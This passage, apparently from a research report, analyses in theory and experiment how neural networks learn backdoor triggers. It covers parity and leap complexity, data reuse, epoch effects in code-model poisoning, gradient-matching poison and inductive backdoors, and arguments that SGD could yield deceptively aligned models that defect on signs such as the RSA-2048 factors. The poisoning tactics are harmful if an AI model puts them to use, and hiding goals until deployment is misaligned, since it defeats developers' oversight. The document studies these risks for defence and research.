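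Both applications also use the correlation loss, which falls in proportion to the product of the output and the label, whereas language models train with a different loss. For deep networks, the result assumes that $\kappa$ stays moderate. It doesn't contradict the earlier purpose-built network that learns parities, because the slopes at some of that network's units vanish and $\kappa$ becomes infinite.

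### Where the SQ model is too pessimistic

Barzilai and Shamir also give examples where the SQ model greatly overestimates how much data a problem needs. In the simplest, the label equals one secret bit out of $d$. With 1,000 bits, 20 random examples identify the secret bit with more than 99.9% probability, because each wrong bit has only about a one-in-a-million chance of matching all 20 labels. SGD on a suitable, sparsely connected network also needs only about $\log d$ steps, but the version of the SQ model they analyse predicts a number that grows as a power of $d$.

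That version treats the whole gradient as one answer and limits the length of its error vector. The oracle can therefore put all of the error into the one slope that reveals the secret bit, whereas real sampling noise spreads over all 1,000 slopes. Applying the tolerance to each slope separately removes the problem in this example.

In a harder case, noisy $d\times d$ matrices all contain the same hidden pattern, given by a single vector. An SQ bound implies that a learner needs about $d^2$ matrices to find the vector, but gradient methods need only about $d$. In all these examples, the SQ model makes learning look harder than it is. For a defender who relies on a bound to rule out a trigger, this is more dangerous than making learning look easier than it is.

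### Learning a rule in pieces

How much training an ordinary network needs to learn a rule seems to depend mainly on whether SGD can find the rule's parts one at a time. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this with a quantity called the leap. If bits are written as ±1, any function of them is a weighted sum of products of bits. When these products are put in order, each one introduces some number of new bits, possibly zero. The leap is the largest of these numbers, in the order that makes that largest number as small as possible.

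For a conjunction of four phrases (rule B with $k=4$), let $z_i$ be +1 if phrase $i$ is present and −1 if it is absent. The function

$$\frac{(1+z_1)(1+z_2)(1+z_3)(1+z_4)}{16}$$

is 1 if all four phrases are present and 0 otherwise. Multiplying it out gives a constant, the four single bits, and all the products of two, three or four bits, each with coefficient 1/16. SGD can begin with the single bits, and every later product needs no new ones, so the leap is 1. A parity of four bits is just the product $z_1z_2z_3z_4$. It introduces all four bits at once, so its leap is 4.

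Abbe and colleagues conjecture that single-pass SGD needs about $d^{\max(\text{leap}-1,\,1)}$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. The table gives the resulting estimates for inputs of $d = 1{,}000$ uniformly random bits, ignoring constants.

| Target | Leap | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One bit | 1 | 1,000 |
| Conjunction of four bits | 1 | 1,000 |
| Parity of two bits | 2 | 1,000 |
| Parity of four bits | 4 | 1 billion |
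| Parity of four bits plus parity of two of them | 2 | 1,000 |
| Parity of ten bits | 10 | $10^{27}$ |

There are about 41 billion ways to choose four positions out of 1,000, so around 40 labelled strings are enough in principle to identify the right four. The millionfold gap between the conjunction and the parity of four bits is therefore not due to the amount of information in the data.

Ignoring constants makes the conjunction look easier to learn than it is when $k$ is large. Each phrase then correlates only weakly with the label, unless the attacker chooses the examples carefully, and the leap doesn't account for how weak that correlation is.

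The conjecture covers fully connected networks whose starting weights have no preferred direction. It allows for exceptional targets, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular rule. Abbe and colleagues prove a version for certain Gaussian targets and networks with one hidden layer, trained one layer at a time with the weights kept within fixed limits. Their matching lower bound applies to algorithms that receive noisy averages of a restricted kind, not to SGD itself. Barzilai and Shamir's theorem fills part of this gap by covering SGD for smooth Gaussian targets.

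An experiment with ordinary SGD supports the idea of learning in pieces. Abbe and colleagues trained a network of 300 hidden units on strings of 100 bits. The target was the sum of the first bit and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 bits. The error fell in four stages, separated by long plateaus, as the network learned one term after another. If the target were the product of 14 bits alone, the conjecture implies that learning it would take about $100^{13}$ steps. With the shorter terms included, the largest leap is 5, and learning the whole target took on the order of $100^4$ steps.

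In the fifth row of the table, adding the parity of two of the secret bits to the target reduces the estimate from a billion examples to 1,000. An attacker might therefore make a hard trigger rule easier to learn by including poisoned data that teaches simpler behaviours that depend on some of the same bits. However, those behaviours would appear on more inputs, which would make the backdoor easier to notice. Abbe and colleagues did not study backdoors, and their targets are sums of numbers rather than a choice between two behaviours.

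### How SGD finds a small parity

Barak and colleagues found experimentally that ordinary networks can learn parities of up to four bits on short strings. The signal comes from the slope for each weight. For the weight on bit $i$, the slope depends on the average of $y\,x_i$ times the unit's response, where $y$ is the label. Since $y$ is the product of the $k$ secret bits and $x_i^2=1$, multiplying it by a secret bit removes that bit and leaves a parity of $k-1$ bits, while multiplying it by any other bit gives a parity of $k+1$ bits.

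A unit that starts with small weights on all the bits responds roughly to their sum, which correlates more strongly with short parities than with long ones. Abbe and colleagues put the correlation at around $d^{-(k-1)/2}$ for a secret bit and $d^{-(k+1)/2}$ for any other bit. For $k=4$ and $d=1{,}000$, these are about 1 in 32,000 and 1 in 32 million. The inverse square of the larger correlation is $d^{k-1}$, or a billion, which matches the leap estimate.

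The error doesn't reveal this progress. Barak and colleagues analyse an idealised network that multiplies the outputs of $k$ linear units. If each of four units has reached a tenth of its final strength, their product is one ten-thousandth of its final value, and the predictions are still close to chance. They prove that, in the limit of very small steps, the error stays at or above 49% for nearly all of the training time before convergence. A developer who watched only the attack success rate would therefore see almost no warning before a parity backdoor appeared.

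How long training took to succeed depended mostly on the random starting weights. When Barak and colleagues repeated training from the same starting weights with different examples, the error fell at similar times. They also found that SGD, unlike Gaussian elimination, can tolerate some wrong labels.

For a network with one hidden layer, the theorem of Barak and colleagues requires about $d^{k+1}$ examples. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reduces this to about $d^{k-1}$ with sign SGD, a variant that moves each weight up or down by the same amount, whatever the size of its slope. The exception is weights whose slopes fall below a small threshold, which don't move. This removes most of the noise at the irrelevant positions. For four bits out of 1,000, the two theorems give $10^{15}$ and $10^9$ examples, again ignoring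 constants.

Kou and colleagues use batches of about $d^{k-1}$ examples and only about $k\log d$ steps. The number of hidden units grows exponentially with $k$ but doesn't depend on $d$. For four secret bits, 16 units can compute the parity exactly, one for each pattern of signs on those bits. However, each unit raises its weighted sum to the power $k$, so the designer has to know the number of secret bits in advance. The theorem shows that a gradient method can reach the SQ limit, but not that a standard network would. Sign SGD is closer to common practice than the network is, because Adam, a common training algorithm for large models, behaves similarly under some settings.

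At 100 tokens each, a billion poisoned examples would take up 100 billion tokens, compared with the 420,000 that were enough to teach language models to produce gibberish after a fixed string. For short codes, $d^{k-1}$ is much smaller, at 900 for three secret bits out of 30 and 27,000 for four. These are growth rates for random bit strings and small networks, so they are only a rough guide to how much poisoned data a language model would need. Still, they suggest that the length of the code and the number of secret bits matter far more than whether the rule is a parity.

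### Does memory limit single-pass learning?

A single pass also limits learners that don't use gradients. In *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, Raz (2016) considers a learner that reads random strings of $n$ bits labelled by a secret parity. The learner can always get another random example, but it can't return to an old one that it hasn't stored. Raz proves that any learner with less than $n^2/25$ bits of memory needs exponentially many examples, whatever algorithm it uses.

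For $n$ = 1,000, the memory limit is 40,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes. A learner with less memory needs at least $2^{n/25}$ examples, about a trillion, according to the survey *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023). Gaussian elimination avoids the problem by storing the equations, which takes about $(n+1)^2$ bits according to *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017), or 125 kilobytes here.

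Raz's limit for 1,000-bit strings is 40,000 bits, which 2,500 weights of 16 bits each can hold. A network with a billion such weights holds 400,000 times as much, and the limit would exceed its memory only for strings longer than about 630,000 bits. The bound also assumes that the parity can be over any set of positions. For parities with few secret bits, the survey describes a similar result, but it applies only if the number of secret bits grows with the length of the string, so it doesn't cover a fixed four.

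*Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) describes extensions of the memory bounds to learners that read the data several times. But an ordinary network has enough memory to learn a large parity, since its weights have room for every equation that Gaussian elimination would need. It fails because SGD adds each example to the weights as a small correction instead of storing it as an equation, and for a large parity these corrections almost cancel out.

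## What does training on the same data repeatedly add?

The single-pass bounds rely on each example being new, so that the current weights are independent of it. Data reuse removes this independence, because the first update on an example leaves information about its label in the weights. For some targets, though not for parity, this information greatly reduces the amount of data SGD needs.

### The second gradient on the same example

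Take a single unit that outputs $\sigma(w\cdot x)$, where $\sigma$ is its response curve, and start it at $w=0$. With the squared loss, only one part of the gradient involves the label $y$. We keep that part and leave out its constant factor. A step with learning rate $\eta$ on the example $(x,y)$ then gives

$$w_1 = \eta\,\sigma'(0)\,y\,x$$

If the unit receives the same input again, its weighted sum is $w_1\cdot x = cy$, where $c=\eta\,\sigma'(0)\,\|x\|^2$. The unit's response to this input now depends on the label. The second step adds $\eta\,y\,\sigma'(cy)\,x$ to the weights, and expanding $\sigma'$ around zero turns this into

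$$\eta\left(\sigma'(0)\,y + \sigma''(0)\,c\,y^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma'''(0)\,c^2y^3 + \dots\right)x$$

For a fresh example $(x',y')$, the weighted sum would be proportional to $y\,(x\cdot x')$, which contains the old label instead of the new one, so the example would not supply the higher powers of its own label. The sum would also be small, because $x\cdot x'$ is typically around 32 for random inputs with 1,000 dimensions, while $\|x\|^2$ is around 1,000. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) gives this calculation and credits the idea to *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024). Two steps are enough only if $\eta$ is not much smaller than one over the number of dimensions, because otherwise $c$ is negligible.

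Powers of $y$ help, for example, when the inputs are Gaussian and the label is $y = z^3-3z$, where $z$ is the component of the input along a secret direction. The average of $yz$ is $3-3=0$, so the first step does not move the weights towards the secret direction on average. The average of $y^2z$ is also zero, because $y^2$ is the same for $z$ and $-z$. But the average of $y^3z$ is 324, so the third term of the second gradient has a clear component along the secret direction.

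### How much data does reuse save?

Researchers grade such targets by their information exponent. Any well-behaved function of $z$ is a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials, a standard family whose members are uncorrelated when $z$ is Gaussian. The information exponent is the lowest degree that appears in this sum, ignoring the constant term. It corresponds to the leap for a single secret direction. The target $z^3-3z$ is the third Hermite polynomial, so its information exponent is 3.

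Applying a function to the labels, such as cubing them, can lower the exponent. The generative exponent is the lowest exponent any such function can achieve, and it is at most 2 for every polynomial target. The table uses Lee and colleagues' growth rates for polynomial targets on 1,000 input dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Information exponent | Single-pass SGD | Lower bound for correlational queries | SGD that uses each batch twice |
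|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 million | 32,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 billion | 1 million | 1,000 |
| 5 | 1 trillion | 32 million | 1,000 |

Correlational queries are averages of the label times some function of the input, as in the gradient of the squared loss. Abbe and colleagues had therefore conjectured that even reusing data could not achieve values below those in the third column, but both teams disproved this.

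Dandi and colleagues proved that two gradient steps on the same batch are enough for the weights to learn a secret direction if some polynomial of the label correlates with the input along that direction. The batch size only has to grow in proportion to the number of dimensions. In a simulation with 5,000 dimensions and a batch of 15,000 examples, a single unit learned the secret direction of $z^3-3z$ in two steps when both steps used the same batch, but did not learn it when each step used a fresh batch.

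Finding the direction is only part of learning the target, but Lee and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer can then reach a low error. Their algorithm draws a fresh batch every two steps, so it uses each example only twice while finding the direction. It also trains the layers one at a time, needs specially chosen response curves and adds a step to stabilise training. The unstated constant grows exponentially with the degree of the polynomial, so the last column of the table shows how the requirement grows with the input but does not predict its actual size.

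An experiment with a more ordinary network supports the theory. Lee and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on a rescaled $z^3-3z$, taking 16,384 steps on one fixed batch. The error on new inputs became low once the batch had roughly as many examples as the input had dimensions. Single-pass SGD failed to find the direction even with a number of examples on the order of the square of the dimension.

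Symmetric targets gain less from repeated data. For the fourth Hermite polynomial, $z$ and $-z$ have the same label, so no power of the label correlates with $z$. Dandi and colleagues proved that training cannot find the target's direction in any fixed number of steps when the batch grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. The algorithm of Lee and colleagues can still learn these targets from slightly more data, because it takes many more steps and gradually amplifies the small overlap between the random starting weights and that direction.

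Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries*, show that changing the loss can also give these savings, in a single pass over the data. The slope of the absolute loss $|f(x)-y|$ depends only on whether the output is above or below the label, so it is a nonlinear function of the label from the first step. This makes gradient queries as powerful as general statistical queries, whereas with the squared loss and fresh data they are only as powerful as correlational queries.

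### Yes-or-no labels

A trigger rule has only two possible values. If we write them as +1 and −1, then $y^2=1$ and $y^3=y$, so the higher powers contain nothing new. The whole label-dependent factor in the second step reduces to

$$y\,\sigma'(cy) = \frac{\sigma'(c)-\sigma'(-c)}{2} + y\,\frac{\sigma'(c)+\sigma'(-c)}{2}$$

The first term is the same for every trigger rule. The second is a multiple of $y$, which a fresh example would also provide. If the unit starts from nonzero weights, both terms also depend on the input, but the label still appears only as a factor of $y$. The same holds for labels of 0 and 1, because then $y^2=y$.

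Joshi and colleagues confirm that general statistical queries are no more powerful than correlational ones when labels are +1 or −1, though the gap can be arbitrarily large for real-valued labels. Reyzin describes the same equivalence for any class of yes-or-no rules when the learner knows the input distribution. So neither repeating examples nor changing the loss gives SGD a new kind of signal about a parity.

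We can check this directly for parity. Flipping two secret bits reverses each of them but leaves the label, and so any function of it, unchanged. The average of either bit times any function of the label must therefore be zero. The same argument works for the product of three Gaussian inputs, $z_1z_2z_3$, which Dandi and colleagues list among the targets that are hard even with reuse. The squared label is always 1 for parity, but with Gaussian inputs it tends to be larger when $z_1$ is far from zero, so it still holds some information about which inputs matter.

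Troiani, Dandi and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental computational limits of weak learnability in high-dimensional multi-index models*, extend the negative result beyond particular versions of gradient descent. They analyse an algorithm that is provably the best among first-order iterative methods, a large class that includes gradient descent with repeated passes. The algorithm needs a minimum number of examples per input dimension to learn some directions. For a small set of directions, similar to those in a parity, no fixed number per dimension is enough. The theory assumes Gaussian inputs and very high dimensions.

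They also find that a hard direction can become learnable if the target links it to an easier one. Single-pass SGD learns some rules in pieces in a similar way, but reusing data makes this work for a much larger class of targets. An attacker who adds easier behaviours to help the model learn a hard trigger might therefore have more options when the developer reuses data. Nobody has tested this on a backdoor, and a yes-or-no label would again remove part of the advantage.

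Repeated passes over the same data give the network more updates on a parity, but at the start of training they do not make the signal clearer. When the parity depends on four secret bits out of 1,000, the sampling error with a million examples is about 32 times as large as the useful correlation. A second pass over those examples leaves the error unchanged, whereas a million new examples would reduce it. This argument applies only while the weights have barely moved.

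The yes-or-no argument also depends on what the attacker puts in the labels. Under Kaneko's weighted-sum rule, for example, the label records only whether the remainder is at least 512. If the attacker instead trained the model to output the remainder itself, the label would have 1,024 possible values and its powers could contain new information. That would remove this obstacle, but the model might still be unable to learn the rule.

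### Several passes with limited memory

Raz's memory bound applies to a learner that sees each example once. With a second pass in the same order, the learner can store something during the first pass that makes the later examples partly predictable, so lower bounds are much harder to prove. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning*, by Lyu, Tal, Wu and Yang, cites a result by Garg, Raz and Tal (2019) that a two-pass learner of parities on $n$ bits needs either about $n^{1.5}$ bits of memory or at least about $2^{\sqrt n}$ examples. The paper strengthens this bound to memory of order $n^2$ or a number of examples exponential in $n$, which is the same trade-off as for a single pass, apart from constants.

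They prove a similar result for any fixed number of passes $q$. The learner needs at least $n^2/c_q$ bits of memory or $e^{n/c_q}$ examples, where

$$c_q = C\cdot 100^{3^q}$$

and $C$ is a fixed constant. For three passes, $c_q$ is $10^{54}$ times $C$, so the bound has no force for strings of any realistic length. It establishes how the requirements grow, but not what a learner with three passes over 1,000-bit strings could do.

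More passes help a little. Lyu and colleagues also give an algorithm that learns parities in $q$ passes with memory of order $n^2/\log q$, so about a thousand passes would reduce the memory by roughly a factor of ten, ignoring constants. If the number of passes can grow like $n^{O(\log n)}$, memory proportional to $n$ is enough. As with a single pass, none of these memory limits would stop a large network from learning parities.

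### How epochs affect a backdoor

Reusing data mainly helps a model learn simple triggers by adding more updates, since these triggers don't need a new kind of signal. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, measured this in three models that write short summaries of computer code: CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART. They fine-tuned the models on Java functions and made some of them return a fixed false summary when the trigger was present. The standard training set had 10,000 functions, and training ran for ten epochs, or passes over the set, with a batch size of 1.

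They used three kinds of trigger. The first was a fixed line of code that never runs. The second was a template with a choice of two keywords, 101 numbers and four messages, which allows 808 different lines. The third was a comment that a language model wrote, different for each function.

| Poisoned examples in 10,000 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | Zero after training |
| 5 | Near zero in CodeT5 and PLBART for three epochs, then a sharp rise |
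| 10 | Mostly level after epoch 4 |
| 500 | Above 99% after one epoch |

With five poisoned examples, further training could also weaken the backdoor. The success rate of the fixed trigger in CodeT5+ fell steadily from over 90% at epoch 4 to about 25% at epoch 10. In CodeT5, the template trigger became less effective between epochs 7 and 10. The false-positive rate showed no clear trend.

The results suggest that the number of different poisoned examples matters, not just the total number of updates on them. With five poisoned examples, the fixed trigger worked on CodeT5+ over 90% of the time by epoch 4, after 20 updates. With three examples, the success rate was around zero after ten epochs, or 30 updates. This comparison isn't conclusive, because a backdoor from three examples might have appeared earlier in training and then faded.

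The amount of clean data also mattered. Wang, Yang and colleagues kept the number of poisoned examples at 20 and enlarged the training set. With the fixed trigger, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 70% in CodeT5 and above 60% in CodeT5+ for sets of 100,000 to 300,000 functions, but fell to 2% and 3% with 454,451 functions. The highest rate for any trigger at that size was 14%. PLBART never learned the backdoor from 20 examples in sets of 100,000 or more. In the single-pass experiments of Souly and colleagues, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their proportion, but here that was true only up to a point. One possible reason is that training for ten epochs comes closer to fully minimising the loss, which the laws of Seddik and Seddik assume.

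Batch size had a large effect too. With ten poisoned examples, the average success rate fell from over 80% at a batch size of 1 to under 5% at 32. Wang, Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to clean examples diluting the poisoned one in the same batch. But larger batches also meant fewer updates, about 3,100 instead of 100,000 over ten epochs. At a batch size of 32, PLBART scored 2.7 for the quality of its ordinary summaries, compared with about 18 for a normally trained model, so it had barely learned its main task. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the drop came from dilution and how much from too little training.

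### Fitting the examples instead of the trigger

Wang, Yang and colleagues think the decline after epoch 4 probably comes from overfitting. With only five poisoned functions, the model may memorise each one whole and stop relying on the trigger. Kaneko's models similarly fitted the training examples for the weighted-sum rule without learning the rule.

A linear model shows how this can happen even with an easy trigger. Suppose there are $m$ poisoned inputs of length 1. The trigger accounts for a share $s$ of each input's squared length, and the rest of each input is at right angles to everything else. The correct output is 1 for all of them. Ignore the clean data, start with zero weights and train until the model fits every poisoned example exactly. The weights are then a multiple of the sum of the poisoned inputs, and the output on a new input with the same trigger is

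$$\frac{ms}{1-s+ms}$$

If the trigger makes up 10% of the input, the model's reliance on it is 0.10 after training on one poisoned example, 0.36 after five, 0.53 after ten and 0.85 after fifty. Further epochs do not change these values, because the error on the training examples is already zero. The model relies more on the trigger only if it is trained on more poisoned examples in which the trigger has different surroundings.

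This explains a limit on what repetition can achieve, but not a decline. Clean data could cause the decline, because parts of the fixed trigger also occur in ordinary code, and its rarest piece appears in about 1% of the functions. Once the model recognises the five poisoned functions by their other features, it can weaken its response to the trigger to fit clean functions better without making new errors on the poisoned ones. Removing the trigger from the five training functions would test this. A model that had memorised them would still return the false summary, while a model that relied on the trigger would not. The false-positive rate on unseen functions cannot reveal this kind of memorisation.

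### Duplicates in a single pass

When a document appears twice in a corpus, the second copy plays the same role in single-pass training as the second step in the derivation above. Dandi and colleagues remark that real datasets contain many identical or very similar examples, so single-pass training on them should behave like training with reuse. They offer this as a heuristic, without proof.

An update on one input also affects the unit's response to near-copies, but less than its response to exact copies. If two input vectors have the same length and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, an update on the first changes the unit's weighted sum on the second by 80% as much as if the second were an exact copy. Poisoned documents with the same trigger are near-copies in this sense, though they may be only slightly similar if the trigger is short.

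Training examples that come between two copies interfere with the trace left by the first. For random inputs with $d$ dimensions, each such example randomly raises or lowers the weighted sum by about $1/\sqrt d$ as much as the trace does. After about $d$ examples, the interference is as large as the trace. This estimate assumes that all updates are of similar size. It suggests that copies far apart in a large corpus provide less of the benefit than two consecutive steps on one batch.

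For a yes-or-no trigger, the extra powers of the label don't help, and copies mainly add updates. An attacker who can place 250 documents in a corpus gets the same number of poisoned updates in a single pass from 250 different documents as from five copies each of 50. If the trigger makes up 2% of each input, the output on new triggers in the linear model is 0.84 with the 250 different documents and 0.51 with the 50 that each appear five times.

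## Can a model acquire a trigger that its training data never show?

Whether a model can learn a trigger missing from its training data depends on how the trigger relates to the examples it does see. A random secret string has nothing in common with other strings, so the model cannot learn it from them. A broader condition, such as the presence of other AI agents, has many signs, and a model that learns the condition from some of them can respond to others. In deceptive alignment, the condition would be evidence that training is over.

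### A secret string

Suppose the trigger is one secret string of $n=100$ bits, so there are about $10^{30}$ candidates. A training set of a billion random strings almost certainly doesn't include the secret, so every string in it has a normal answer. The data would be the same if the secret were any other string outside the set. The training set therefore rules out a billion candidates and leaves the rest equally likely.

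Let $A$ be the set of strings on which the trained model misbehaves. If the training data do not depend on the secret $x^*$, then

$$\Pr(x^* \in A) = \frac{|A|}{2^n}$$

The right-hand side is also the model's false-positive rate on random strings. So on average, whatever the training algorithm, the attack success rate equals the false-positive rate and balanced accuracy is 50%. If a model misbehaves on a thousand strings, the probability that the secret string is one of them is below $10^{-27}$.

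*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) proves the same thing for secret responses. If someone draws a token at random from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, a model that is independent of the draw has that token among its top $\ell$ guesses with probability $\ell/V$. For a secret response of five tokens and a vocabulary of 49,136, the chance that every token is among the model's top 20 guesses is about $10^{-17}$.

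But they also show that a secret can be absent from the data and still influence them. Their method lets the owner of a dataset check whether someone else's model was trained on it. The owner picks a secret prompt and response, then searches for other texts that maximise

$$\cos\left(\nabla_\Theta L(\text{secret response given secret prompt}),\ \nabla_\Theta L(\text{poisoned text})\right)$$

A training step on such a text moves the weights in roughly the same direction as a step on the secret itself. The owner computes the gradients on her own model because she can't see the weights of the model she wants to test.

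Bouaziz and colleagues tested gradient matching with four secrets, each with a five-token response, on a model with 1.4 billion weights. The poisoned texts made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. The probability that an independent model would match the secret responses as well as this one did was about $10^{-55}$, which means well over half of the 20 secret tokens were among the model's top guesses. For comparison poison that only paired single prompt tokens with single response tokens, the probability was about 0.0016, so gradient matching did much more than link pairs of tokens.

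The counting argument therefore requires training data that are independent of the secret, which is a stronger condition than not containing it. A defender who searches the data for the secret would find nothing, but the poisoned texts are conspicuous, and Bouaziz and colleagues could easily filter them out by perplexity or with a text-quality classifier. The method also assumes that the owner knows the other model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

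Training also cannot directly remove a model's reaction to a string that never appears in the training data, because the string contributes nothing to the gradient. If earlier poisoning or an edit to the weights caused the reaction, it can fade only as a side effect of other updates.

Such side effects do happen. Clean fine-tuning, for example, nearly erased the early backdoors studied by Souly and colleagues, but the effects are hard to predict. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports a test on a Llama model with two backdoors, one triggered by ten owl emojis. Training the model to stop reacting to the owls noticeably weakened the other backdoor, but removing that one had little effect on the owl backdoor.

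### Conditions learned from related examples

A backdoor is inductive if the model infers the condition or the behaviour from related data instead of copying both from examples. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) tests this with coding models that learned to insert security flaws when there were signs that they were working alongside other AI agents. One model was trained on a narrow set of signs and another on a broad set. Both training sets left out five other kinds of sign, such as code changes written by bots or messages between agents in a log file.

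On these five, the broadly trained model inserted flaws in 97.6% of cases according to the study's own checker, and in 66% according to a separate security scanner. The narrowly trained model did so in 18.5%. Two replications, one with a different base model and one with a different random seed, had flaw rates of 100% on the unseen signs and 0% when the model was working alone. The broad training set was also larger, so part of the broadly trained model's advantage may come from the amount of data rather than its variety.

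Training on a single fixed trigger does much less to make a model generalise. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a backdoor whose trigger cites one section of a technical standard. The researchers tested 42 variants and found that the model had learned a narrow pattern tied to particular tokens. They had expected it to learn a general one, "any technical authority followed by a section number", because they thought this would be simpler to encode than the exact words. An attacker who controls training can try to make a backdoor more general, and *Lilith* (2026) proposes a method for making one respond to related triggers that never appear in training.

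Both results fit the theory of simple triggers, in which the gradient strengthens the response to whatever the poisoned examples share. When the wording varies and only the concept stays constant, the concept correlates most reliably with the behaviour, and a pretrained model may already have a detector for it.

The behaviour can generalise along with the condition. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated ways. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. They then asked questions that had nothing to do with recipes, in pairs:

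| Ordinary question | Misaligned answers | Version about the sea or fish | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a quick buck | 0% | The same in the maritime industry | 4.3% |
| What to do when bored on a road trip | 0% | The same on a fishing trip | 8.7% |
| Whom to invite from history to a dinner party | 0% | The same for a seafood dinner | 1.4% |

The training data contained neither these questions nor the harmful advice in some of the answers. The model's score on a standard truthfulness test didn't change, so that test would not have revealed the problem.

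Dubiński and colleagues also used a dataset that Betley and co-authors built in 2025. It mixes 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers match the life of Adolf Hitler, for example that his favourite composer is Wagner. All 90 questions ask for the answer in an unusual format. Without that format, GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on these data identified as ChatGPT and showed no unusual behaviour. With it, the model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time when asked for its name, and gave misaligned answers to 11% of a separate set of questions. Because the training data included the format, the model inferred only the behaviour, apparently by working out whose answers these were and extending them to new questions.

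### Deceptive alignment as a backdoor

*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post from the Alignment Research Center, compares a deceptively aligned model to a backdoored model and a robustly aligned one to the original model. The trigger is any input with clues that the model is no longer in training. This backdoor would come from ordinary training rather than from an attacker, so the analogy treats the training process as the adversary.

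The analogy suggests that deceptive behaviours could survive training if they are rare enough. Suppose a model has a billion weights and trains on about a billion examples. If it misbehaved on one input in a million, it would do so about a thousand times during training, and each time the gradient would push against it. ARC puts the limit on how often a surviving behaviour could occur at roughly one divided by the VC dimension, which for a neural network is similar to the number of weights. A more frequent behaviour would be trained away, assuming the amount of training data grows in proportion to the number of weights.

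The formal detection game that Christiano and colleagues analyse differs from deceptive alignment in how the trigger is chosen. In the game, the trigger is drawn at random, which gives the defender an advantage. In deceptive alignment, it depends on the model's own reasoning about whether it is in training. ARC therefore doubts that defences that work in the game would work against deceptive alignment. For example, one defence trains a new model on the old one's outputs, but the new model could become deceptive for the same reasons. However, a developer can observe the whole training process, while the victim of a hidden attack sees only the trained model.

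The counting argument doesn't rule out such a trigger, because the model does learn about the world from its data. Mark Xu gives an example in *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?*. RSA-2048 is a published number, the product of two large primes, that nobody has factored. A model that had learned this could treat an input containing the two factors as a sign that it was no longer in training. It would not need to store the factors, because it could check them by multiplying. So the trigger would be a string that has never appeared anywhere, but the rule for recognising it is short and uses only public information. It remains an open question whether SGD would produce a model that uses such a rule.

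### Does SGD favour deceptive models?

Xu argues that it would. He assumes that any sufficiently capable model pursues some objective, and distinguishes three kinds of model that could score perfectly in training:

- An internally aligned model has the training objective as its own goal.
- A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of doing whatever the training objective turns out to be, so it accepts corrections to its understanding.
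- A deceptively aligned model has a different goal and performs well in training so that it will be deployed with that goal intact.

He starts with a counting argument. Very few goals match the training objective exactly, but a great many others would give a model a reason to perform well in training, so a randomly chosen model with a perfect score is likely to be deceptive.

However, SGD doesn't select models at random, as its failure to find a large parity shows, so Xu also considers the path that training takes. If a model's goal agrees with the training objective in 99% of cases, only the remaining 1% push the goal closer to the objective, and progress becomes very slow. Meanwhile, learning about the world continues to improve the model's performance. A language model can also learn about SGD, because some of its training text describes it. The model may therefore understand its training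 before its goal is right. It can then perform well on purpose, which removes the errors that would have corrected its goal. In a toy example with growth curves that Xu made up, the model becomes capable of deception at step 125, well before its goal is right.

Xu discusses several objections, and readers of the post continue some of them in the comments.

Developers could train on examples where the model's goal and the training objective disagree. If a model should pick apples but has learned to pick round red things, the examples could include red ornaments and tomatoes. Xu replies that a deceptive model would get these examples right too. One commenter objects that this assumes the model is already deceptive. The commenter argues that early in training, the model has no long-term goals and doesn't know it is being trained, so the examples would correct it before deception could begin.

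Another objection is that a model gains nothing by protecting its goal for later if the goal covers only the current episode, one of the stretches of behaviour that training scores separately. Xu thinks that a goal covering all episodes is simpler, because restricting it to the current one needs extra machinery. The same commenter sees no reason why training would produce long-term goals at all. Unless the model is already deceptive, a goal that extends to later episodes doesn't improve the model's score on the current one and may lower it.

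Deception also takes computation, since the model has to keep checking whether to defect. Xu answers that the checks can be rare and need little computation. For example, a model could look for the factors of RSA-2048 in one episode out of a hundred.

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* separates two accounts that these arguments tend to mix. In one, a model develops a long-term goal for some other reason, and the goal later motivates it to deceive. Carlsmith takes this account seriously but considers the origin of such an ambitious goal one of the account's weaker parts. Developers could also train against such goals before the model understands its situation. However, they might not think of enough test cases or know when the model reaches that understanding, and a model pretrained on text may already be close to it.

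In the other account, SGD creates the long-term goal because deception improves the score. Carlsmith's main objection is that SGD moves in small steps, and each step has to improve the score. Suppose a model's goal is to get gold coins within the current episode. If the goal covered all time, the model might deceive its trainers and score better. But extending the goal slightly beyond the episode may not improve the score at all, in which case the gradient doesn't favour that change. A large parity is hard to learn for the same reason. Carlsmith doesn't consider the objection decisive, because a network with very many weights might offer a gradual path that nobody has thought of.

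If such a path exists, the large number of deceptive goals matters again, because one of them is probably close to the model's current goal. Carlsmith counters that training has already moved the model towards the intended goal. If the model wants round gold things when it should want gold coins, correcting this may be a smaller change than making it want round gold things for all time.

Carlsmith notes that the path might also not matter, because SGD might eventually reach whichever kind of model it is biased towards, wherever it starts. That bias could favour deceptive models because they can have simpler goals, or disfavour them because they use extra computation on their reasoning.

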